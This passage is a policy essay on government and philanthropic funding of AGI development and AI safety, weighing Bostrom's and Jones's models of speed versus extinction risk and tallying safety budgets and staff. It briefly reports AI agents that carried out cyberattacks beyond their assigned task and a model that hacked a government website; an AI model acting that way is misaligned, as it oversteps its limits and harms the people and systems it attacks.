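The most ambitious case for public money comes from national security. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI before anyone else. This was the first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members voted for. The commission's definition of AGI includes surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what others call superintelligence.

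The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted AI equipment to have a "DX rating", the highest priority in a system that puts defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* notes that the commission gave no specific funding plan.

The contracts would have gone to companies that were already building more capable AI with their own money, so much of this spending might have replaced private spending. The DX rating could have moved a project to the front of the queue for chips and electrical equipment, which money alone can't do. But unless manufacturers could produce more, those goods would have been diverted from another customer, quite possibly another American AI company.

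Private spending has since passed the scale of the original Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the wartime project at 0.4% of US GDP. The same share of today's GDP, roughly $30 trillion, would be about $120 billion, a sixth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues write that powerful companies are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects".

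A supporter could answer that the government would be buying something different from what companies build. A company builds what its customers want and may not guard its models well enough against foreign spies. The government might want a system for its own military use, or might not want to depend on companies at all. These are fair points, but the government could address some of them more cheaply by buying systems from the companies or paying for better security at their laboratories. The urgency also depends on what China is doing, and the commission offered little evidence that China was trying to win a race to AGI rather than to build a strong AI industry.

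Hendrycks and colleagues object that a Manhattan Project for AGI would be dangerous. They imagine a compound in the US desert filled with chips and top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. Satellites could easily spot it, and China would have a reason to stop it. The US could dominate China indefinitely if it built a superintelligence and kept control of it, and losing control would endanger everyone, including China. China might therefore secretly interfere with the AI's training or, in an extreme case, attack the data centre.

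They think fear of such sabotage already restrains both countries, much as fear of retaliation restrained the nuclear powers, and they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. As a precedent for a preventive attack, they mention that the US seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The precedent only partly supports their view, because the US did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

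*Superintelligence Strategy* presents this kind of deterrence as potentially stable if countries take care to maintain it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) expresses more doubt. Deterrence by sabotage works only if countries can see their rivals' progress and disrupt it. Security must therefore keep out terrorists and criminals but still let in foreign governments. Training the most advanced models takes many thousands of chips, which are hard to hide, so these conditions probably hold for now. They may stop holding if developers learn to train such models with far fewer chips.

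The threat of sabotage is an argument against a national project to build superintelligence. Refusing public money would not remove the threat, because a government that fears superintelligence has just as much reason to fear a private data centre that is about to produce it. But a national project would probably alarm China more, because the US government would run it and would have announced that it wanted to win. Hendrycks and colleagues do not oppose all public support for AI. For example, they want the US to make more of its own advanced chips because so much production is concentrated in Taiwan.

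### What the Genesis Mission pays for

A year after the commission's report, the US government launched a large AI programme with a different aim. President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the programme, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). People have compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its projects apply AI to problems in fields such as manufacturing, biotechnology and nuclear energy.

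The official language has moved closer to the commission's. By October 2026, the programme had 297 projects, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) described the work as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". The new name could attract political support, but a grant for better nuclear engineering still doesn't fund AGI development.

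The programme's funding is hard to add up, because announcements, requests and actual appropriations may overlap:

| Date | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $320 million | Department of Energy investments in a science cloud, AI models and related projects |
| March 2026 | More than $293 million | Department of Energy money that research teams could apply for |
| April 2026 | $1.2 billion | White House request for the department's AI and quantum office for 2027, which both chambers of Congress rejected |
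| July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Commitments from more than 15 federal agencies |
| October 2026 | $159 million | Awards for second-phase projects |
| November 2026 | $2.5 billion | Total commitments from industry partners so far |
| November 2026 | About $467.8 million | Ceiling for Genesis work at the Department of Energy in a Senate committee's draft budget for 2027 |

FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* gives the December and April figures, and Graham (2026), *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reports the October awards. The agencies' commitments come from a White House release, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (EIN Presswire, 2026). The agencies are contributing datasets and research facilities as well as grants, and it is unclear from the release how much of the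 $5 billion is new money. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports industry's contribution and the votes in Congress.

The $2.5 billion, or 50 cents from industry for each federal dollar, includes computing time and access to the companies' models. The companies might have offered some of this to scientists anyway to win future customers, so the figure doesn't prove that public money attracts private money. Nobody can work out c without knowing what the companies would have done without the federal money.

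Public spending on AI can also displace other public spending. The White House budget that included $1.2 billion for the AI and quantum office would have cut the Department of Energy's Office of Science by 13%, or about $1.1 billion, to $7.1 billion. It would also have cut the National Science Foundation from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, according to Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. These were proposals, and the cuts were not necessarily meant to pay for AI. According to Zhang, Darío Gil, who runs the Genesis Mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. Gil says that a lack of money is limiting what the programme can achieve, although in April the department's chief of staff said it was hard to define exactly how much it needed.

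Cuts to basic science could set AI back more than an AI programme advances it. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, told Liu that the National Science Foundation had supported research behind today's AI for decades, and that future advances might come from biologists, mathematicians or cognitive scientists. Similar long-term funding kept neural network research going when it was unpopular. Restoring the funding later might not undo the damage. David and colleagues describe a study of 25 companies in which an extra dollar of federal energy research raised the companies' own research spending by six cents, while a dollar of cuts reduced it by 44 cents over three years.

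## Would faster AGI development be a gain or a loss?

Speeding up AGI is worth funding only if it is better for AGI to arrive earlier. Grants to AI companies may barely change when it arrives, but a large national project or political help with electricity supply might. Funders can rarely decide whether AGI is built at all, so its total danger matters less here than how much that danger would change if AGI came a year sooner.

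### What people lose while they wait

The philosopher Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. A sufficiently advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

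Suppose a $1 billion grant made AGI arrive one day sooner, and that AGI would end all these deaths. The grant would save 170,000 lives at about $5,900 each. Clinical trials would delay the cures, but the cures would still arrive a day sooner than without the grant, so the cost per life would be the same. The share of deaths that AGI could prevent matters much more. If it were a tenth, the cost would be about $59,000 per life.

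Faster economic growth is another reason to develop AGI sooner. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, which doubles it every 35 years. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers what would happen if AI raised growth to 10% a year, which would double incomes every seven years. Waiting also has dangers, such as war and engineered diseases, which Bostrom thinks a well-aligned superintelligence could help with.

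### Why ten million years of delay could be worth it

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts from an apparently overwhelming case for speed. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars, and that an advanced civilisation could support 10¹⁰ people around each, or 10²³ people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, every second of delay in settling these stars means losing more than ten trillion possible lives. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

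Bostrom nevertheless concludes that a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, should put safety far ahead of speed. Delay would lose a small part of a very long future, while an existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of it. Such a catastrophe would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential.

A simple version of the arithmetic shows how lopsided the comparison is. Let L be the number of years the future could last, each equally valuable, and let p be the chance of reaching it. After a delay of d years, the expected value is p × (L − d). Raising p by one percentage point is then worth a delay of up to:

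d = 0.01 × L ÷ (p + 0.01)

Galaxies last for billions of years. If L is one billion years and p rises from 99% to 100%, d is ten million years. If p rises from 50% to 51%, d is nearly twenty million years. This is why Bostrom claims that reducing existential risk by one percentage point outweighs a delay of more than ten million years.

By the same reasoning, bringing AGI forward by a year adds about a billionth to the length of the future, so it is a loss if it raises existential risk by more than about one in a billion. But if an earlier AGI would lower the total risk, for instance by preventing an engineered pandemic, a utilitarian should want it sooner. Bostrom's argument shows that the effect on risk matters most, but it doesn't settle whether speed raises or lowers that risk.

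It also depends on premises that many people reject. One is that creating a happy person is a benefit in the same way as saving one. Another is that lives in the distant future count as much as lives today. Someone who discounts the future at a constant 1% a year would accept only about one year of delay to raise the chance of survival from 99% to 100%.

### If only people now alive count

Bostrom considered in 2003 what would follow if only existing people mattered. If none of them could live long enough to benefit from settling the stars, each would lose about 40 years of life on average in an extinction. That would be a huge disaster, but comparable to world poverty or disease, so preventing it would not take priority over everything else. If technology might extend their lives enormously, they would have a strong interest in safety, and also in speed, because some would die of old age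 before a slower project finished.

His 2026 paper puts numbers on this. Bostrom does not distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence, and he assumes that success would hold everyone's risk of death at about 0.07% a year, as for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live for about 1,400 more years on average, compared with 40 without AI. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching it now gives a longer life expectancy than never launching it when:

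(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If AI would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%. But hardly anyone has to choose between launching today and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best delays when a year of life counts the same whenever it comes:

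| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The risk falls by a fixed proportion each year. At 10% a year, a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year and to about 19% after 9.4 years. Waiting another year would then cut it by about 1.9 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and a launch would have saved about 81% of them, or 2% of the population. From then on, waiting loses more lives than it saves.

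The 2.5% figure makes short delays look more harmful than they are. It comes from converting a 40-year life expectancy into a constant yearly risk of death (1 ÷ 40), but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population per year. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the error matters less for long delays. Still, a more realistic rate would favour waiting longer in many of these cases.

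Bostrom then adds that safety research will go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 20%. The risk falls by 5% a year until AGI exists, then at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best plan is to pause for about nine months before launch. If someone could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan would be to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than otherwise. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build AGI quickly and then pause before launching it.

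This is a better argument for funding AGI development than the 97% figure because it accounts for the benefits of waiting. But Bostrom assumed the burst of safety progress, and the argument also depends on someone actually pausing. He notes that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead of its competitors. A company that paused alone for 1.3 years would lose that lead. A donor who helped it reach AGI sooner could not make the others wait.

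The statistician Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader expected people to quote it as general support for acceleration, although the calculation leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people, all things considered, and was examining one part of a more complicated moral view. The paper also says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

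### Growth against a chance of extinction

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for growth. In his simplest model, a society runs a powerful AI for T years and then switches it off. While the AI is running, consumption per person grows at rate g, and there is a yearly chance δ that everyone dies. If people survive, they keep the higher consumption forever.

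Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the value of the extra growth exceeds the expected loss of life. Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. In the US, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so he sets the value at 6. This value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them. They should switch the AI off when it reaches g ÷ δ.

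How quickly it rises depends on how fast the marginal value of consumption falls. Suppose growth is 10% and the yearly risk is 1%, so that people should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's level:

| | Logarithmic utility | Faster-falling marginal value |
|---|---|---|
| Utility per year | 6 + ln(c) | 7 − 1/c |
| Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | 6 + ln(c) | 7c − 1 |
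| Consumption when that value reaches 10 | 54.6 times today's | 1.57 times today's |
| Years of running the AI | 40 | 4.5 |
| Total chance of extinction | 33% | 4% |

Both functions give a utility of 6 today. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, so growth never stops being valuable, and people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With the other function, utility can never exceed 7. Even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is now, which isn't worth much risk.

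The acceptable risk also depends on whether AI lengthens lives. Jones's second model uses a single, immediate risk of extinction and the function with a ceiling of 7. In this model, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth and up to 7.1% for infinite consumption. If AI also doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, they should accept up to 29% for the same 10% growth. Extra years of life are still valuable to people who are already rich, so the case for taking large risks rests mainly on medicine, as it does in Bostrom's model.

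Jones describes his yearly risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up". The choice matters a lot, because at 2% the society should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. His simplest model also assumes no growth without AI. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) adds ordinary growth of 2% a year, which makes running the AI less attractive. In one case, this cuts the optimal running time from 37 years to 15.

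### The 2026 calls to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei thought that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment.

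Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported Dario Amodei's call to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Neither Amodei nor Altman signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. Amodei says models at the time could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant cyberattacks.

These statements are some evidence that progress is too fast, because the companies' leaders see models before the public does and a slowdown could cost them revenue. But they also have reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took the essay for marketing. Shared limits on the pace could also protect the leading companies from competitors. Still, it would be odd for a government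 to pay these companies to go faster while they are asking for more time.

The value of delaying AGI depends on how much safer the delay would make it. Even if AGI would end all deaths, a two-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 1.5% of the people now alive, at present death rates. If the risk of AGI killing everyone is 10% and two years of work would halve it, the delay reduces the risk by 5 percentage points and saves lives on balance. If the risk is 1%, halving it reduces it by only half a percentage point, and the delay causes more deaths than it prevents. For a utilitarian who gives the distant future full weight, the delay is worth it in both cases.

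People who want a slowdown disagree about what a year or two could achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks reducing the risk that far would probably require an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first.

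The objection that restraint hands the lead to someone else is serious. If a rival takes the lead and develops AGI just as fast, the world gets no extra time and may get a less careful developer. Governments also had not agreed to slow down together. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back. But the objection applies mainly to pauses and strict limits. A government that merely refuses to subsidise AGI development gives up little of its country's lead if private investors would have paid for the same work.

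### Speeding up protection first

A funder can also try to change the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002 Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors developed the idea in 2022 as a principle for governments and other funders. They recommend prioritizing technologies that make a risky technology safer, defend people against it or replace it with a less dangerous one.

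Suppose AGI will arrive in ten years and a safeguard it needs will take twelve. Delaying AGI by two years would close the gap, but if AGI could end all deaths, about 124 million people would die because of the delay. Finishing the safeguard two years sooner would close the same gap without delaying AGI's benefits.

Work that makes AI safer includes alignment research, while better computer security and vaccines could defend people against attacks that AI makes easier. Specialised medical AI could provide some of the benefits people hope to get from AGI, which would make waiting for AGI less harmful. For example, Bostrom writes in his 2026 paper that if age-related decline slowed by 90% within five years, people could wait 50 years for AGI with a lower risk of death than they would face in ten years of waiting today.

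Protective and dangerous work are hard to separate, as the RLHF example showed. Researchers also learn about safety from more capable models, which Amodei describes as a rich source of insight into what can go wrong. A funder can still compare how much a project speeds up safeguards with how much it speeds up AGI. A project that brings a safeguard forward by a year and AGI by a month narrows the gap between them by eleven months, while one that brings both forward by a year leaves the gap unchanged.

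The size of the risk is also hard to estimate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the idea of a fixed probability of disaster, because the danger depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. This uncertainty weakens the case for speed as much as the case for delay, since both need an estimate of how an earlier AGI would change the risk. It weakens the case for safeguards less, because a safeguard that works is useful whether the risk is 1% or 20%, though the size of the risk affects how much to spend on it.

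Better safeguards could also encourage developers to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. A company might refuse to launch an AGI with a 30% chance of killing everyone but be willing to launch at 10%. A technique that cut the risk from 30% to 10% would make the system safer, but it would also lead the company to launch, exposing people to a 10% risk they would otherwise have avoided, at least for a while.

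## How have money and staffing for AI safety research changed?

AI safety research has far more money and skilled people than it had ten years ago, but nobody has kept one consistent record of the growth. Some estimates count what organisations spent, others count what donors promised, and a few include money that donors only expect to give. Figures from different years are comparable only if they count the same thing.

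### The first few million dollars

One of the earliest careful estimates comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that promotes using evidence to do as much good as possible. In early 2017 it added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. They spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Spending rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some kind of safety programme. CEA gave two forecasts for 2017, $9.09 million and $10.5 million. The lower one leaves out courses in rational thinking, which probably explains most of the difference, since CEA guessed $1 million for them.

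CEA tried to count money when researchers spent it, not when donors announced it. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Elon Musk gave $10 million, awarded research grants in 2015. CEA assumed the recipients spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. If it had counted the awards instead, 2015 would probably have looked like a peak.

Even counted this way, spending grew faster than research did. CEA assumed that a safety researcher at a company cost $300,000 a year, including computing and overheads. Someone who left a poorly funded nonprofit for OpenAI could therefore cost about ten times as much while doing similar work. Several important researchers moved to OpenAI or Google DeepMind around that time.

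Estimates for the following years are rougher. 80,000 Hours put grants from donors in the effective altruism movement at about $40 million in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord thought the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. A single grant could also distort a year's total. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made a $30 million grant to OpenAI, about three times what CEA expected the entire field to spend that year. Some totals count the grant as technical safety funding, but it was for general support, so it could equally have paid for AGI development.

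### What Coefficient Giving has committed

The best recent funding data cover only one donor, Coefficient Giving. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and helping organisations start or grow). It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 figure. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

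| Year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by organisations focused on existential risk from AI |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | The same |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | The same |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Grants from effective altruist donors |
| 2023 | About $46 million | Open Philanthropy's published grants for AI safety |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
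| 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | The same, as projected during the year |

The table can't support a growth rate for the whole period. The 2023 and 2024 figures describe the same donor, but the first comes from an outsider's tally of published grants and the second from the donor's own accounts. The apparent rise from $46 million to $168 million may partly reflect grants that the outsider missed or put in another category.

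The figures from 2024 onwards are also commitments, which are made before the money is spent. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, or about $23 million a year. They also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. If all of Coefficient Giving's grants paid out evenly over three years, starting in the year of the commitment, those from 2024 to 2026 would pay out about $506 million in 2026, half of the headline figure. The growth would still be remarkable, but researchers would receive much of the money after the year in which it was committed.

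### The other donors

A digest of AI safety funders compiled in 2026 gives a wider view. It lists 11 funders, which together gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and might give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Most of the numbers are guesses based on public information, and the five largest expected amounts for 2026 show how rough some of them are:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
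|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | The funder's own projection |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Growth in the total on its website from January to June, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Guess based on $130 million of grants so far and a plan to give $1 billion to all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | A job advertisement |
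| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Middle of a planned range of $20 million to $40 million |

If these guesses are about right, Coefficient Giving's share of the total will fall from roughly three quarters to a little over half. This shift matters to researchers whose work Coefficient Giving has declined to fund. But it depends heavily on the figures for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, which are among the least reliable. The foundation's programme on AI risks also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so not all of its $250 million would go to AI safety research.

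The digest lists $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025, while Coefficient Giving's own figure is $351 million. The digest counted public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Neither figure is wrong, but comparing $351 million for 2025 with a wider measure for 2026 would exaggerate the growth.

Some money also appears twice in the digest because funders give to one another. Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaker, received its initial funding from Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Dustin Moskovitz, who funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that recently began making grants, gets money from Coefficient Giving. This overlap is small, since Lightcone Commons, BlueDot and the grant platform Manifund together account for only $30 million of the $1.8 billion.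 Longview could cause more double counting because it mostly advises other donors, and both Longview and a donor might report the same grant.

The risk of double counting is greater for anyone who adds research groups' budgets to their funders' grants. The research nonprofit FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all of which are already in the digest.

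### What governments pay

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body devoted to testing advanced AI. It began as a taskforce, for which the government announced £100 million in April 2023. The institute tests leading models before their release and advises officials, as well as doing its own research and giving grants to outside researchers, so not all of its budget goes to research.

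DSIT (2025), the British science and technology department, allocated the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and then £60 million a year for the four years to 2029/30, or £240 million in total. The department described the £240 million as enough to maintain current operations, but because the yearly amount stays flat while prices rise, the institute's funding would shrink in real terms.

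The plan changed in October 2026, when the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) confirms that the Budget included the money a few days later. The announcement followed several security incidents involving AI models. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* mentions an OpenAI model that had hacked an Australian government website for health statistics.

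The Treasury didn't give a period for the £120 million, although it did for some other items in the same package. Spread over the four years of the existing plan, the money would add £30 million a year to the institute's budget, or 50%. Spread over two years, it would double the budget, which would then fall back. The Treasury also announced £165 million for protection against biological threats, £60 million for AI-based cyber defence and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in computer systems. Most of this other money will pay for defences against attacks, not research on making AI itself safe, so counting all four items (£415 million) as AI safety funding would overstate the increase.

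The American counterpart is much smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Federal Budget IQ quotes Congress's explanation of the budget as providing "up to" $10 million, so the figure is a ceiling. The money comes out of at least $55 million for all AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the measurement agency that houses the centre. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including the software company Workday and the University of California, Berkeley, asked Congress to raise both amounts.

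A bill that a House committee approved unanimously would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. The funding gap is probably wider. At the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (£120 million to $161 million), the institute's £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times CAISI's $10 million.

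Governments also pool money with other funders, which makes their contributions easy to count twice. The Alignment Project, the international research fund led by the British institute, started in 2025 with £15 million. It offered grants of up to £1 million and free computing from Amazon (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #62*). The fund later grew to more than £27 million as other backers joined. Canada contributed $1 million for four projects, each receiving up to $165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Some of the £27 million is probably already counted in the British institute's budget, and some may be counted in Schmidt Sciences' figures. In the US, the National Science Foundation's $20 million safety programme for 2023 and 2024 included $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

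Avoiding double counting can lead to undercounting. One history of the field, based on 323 documented events, concluded that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. To avoid counting any dollar twice, it added up individual grants and left out donors' annual totals. That gave about $335 million from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, but Coefficient Giving alone committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025. The sum must have missed much of the philanthropy, so it's weak evidence that governments had become the larger funders.

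Governments still appeared to provide less money than private donors in 2025. The British institute had £66 million (about $89 million) and CAISI had at most $10 million, compared with the digest's figure of $550 million from private donors. The three add up to roughly $650 million. That total leaves out several governments, including Canada, Australia and the European Union, but includes some multi-year grants. Private donors seemed likely to pull further ahead in 2026.

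### What AI companies spend on their own safety teams

These totals each leave out most of what AI companies spend on in-house safety research, which outsiders have mostly had to guess. CEA estimated that all companies together spent $1.6 million in 2016, based on conversations with researchers about how they divided their time. At the end of that year, Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just joined.

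Around 2023, four companies together spent about $32 million a year on their AI safety teams, according to one estimate with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate is based on the likely size of each team: 10 to 40 people at Anthropic, 5 to 20 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 5 to 15 at Conjecture, a small British company. It equals the number of researchers times their usual salary, times about two to cover everything else.

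Doubling salaries to estimate total costs is the doubtful step, because the multiplier came from the accounts of nonprofits. Total costs were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did mainly mathematical work, and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, which ran experiments on models. A company with its own data centres might use far more computing per researcher. For example, a safety team that ran 1,000 chips all year at $2 an hour each would spend about $17.5 million on them, as much as 29 researchers would cost at $600,000 each. An estimate based on salaries would miss most of that.

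In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after the team's two leaders left. The promise does not show how much computing power the team actually used.

Even a company that published its accounts would have to decide how much of its spending on RLHF to count as safety research. The possible error is large compared with the known totals. One thousandth of the $725 billion that the four big technology companies planned to invest in 2026 is $725 million, which is more than private donors gave to the whole field in 2025. The companies could spend that much on safety without it showing in any outside total, though this doesn't mean that they do.

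Companies' gifts to outside researchers are easier to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the AI Safety Fund it announced in late 2023 has over $10 million. OpenAI offered another $10 million in grants in December 2023.

### How many people work on AI safety

A list of organisations compiled in 2025 suggests that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety, compared with about 400 in 2022. (Two people who each work half their time on safety make one full-time equivalent.)

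| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

By these figures, technical staff doubled in three years, while staff in other areas grew fivefold. A campaigner at Pause AI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful systems, counts toward the 1,100 but does no safety research. The figure of 600 is therefore the better measure of research staffing.

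That figure is probably too low. The person who compiled the list used an AI search tool to find organisations and estimated staff numbers from their websites. This method finds groups with "AI safety" in their descriptions, but it easily misses a university professor who works on the same problems under another name. A researcher who commented on the count thought it significantly underestimated the field for this reason, and pointed to Chinese research institutes as another likely gap. The list's figures for technical safety staff at Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30) and OpenAI (15) are also guesses from outside the companies.

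Other errors make the count too high. The list includes all 25 staff of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, but someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of advanced AI. Apart Research, a small nonprofit, appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The commenter who called the count too low expected the omissions to outweigh such mistakes. He suggested treating the count as the number of people at AI safety organisations, not the number of people working on AI safety.

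The 2025 list can also be used to check the funding figures. Technical staff grew by about 26% a year on average, while Coefficient Giving's commitments more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. The two measures cover different groups, but the gap is too large for that to be the only reason. Some of the money will pay for later years. Some is going into higher salaries and more computing for the same number of people, both of which Coefficient Giving has encouraged.

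### Safety papers at AI conferences

Published papers include safety research by people who don't work for a safety organisation. In 2026, researchers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. The model read each paper's title and abstract and assigned it to one of four groups: AI safety (which covered advanced systems and misalignment), reliability and truthfulness, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

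| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

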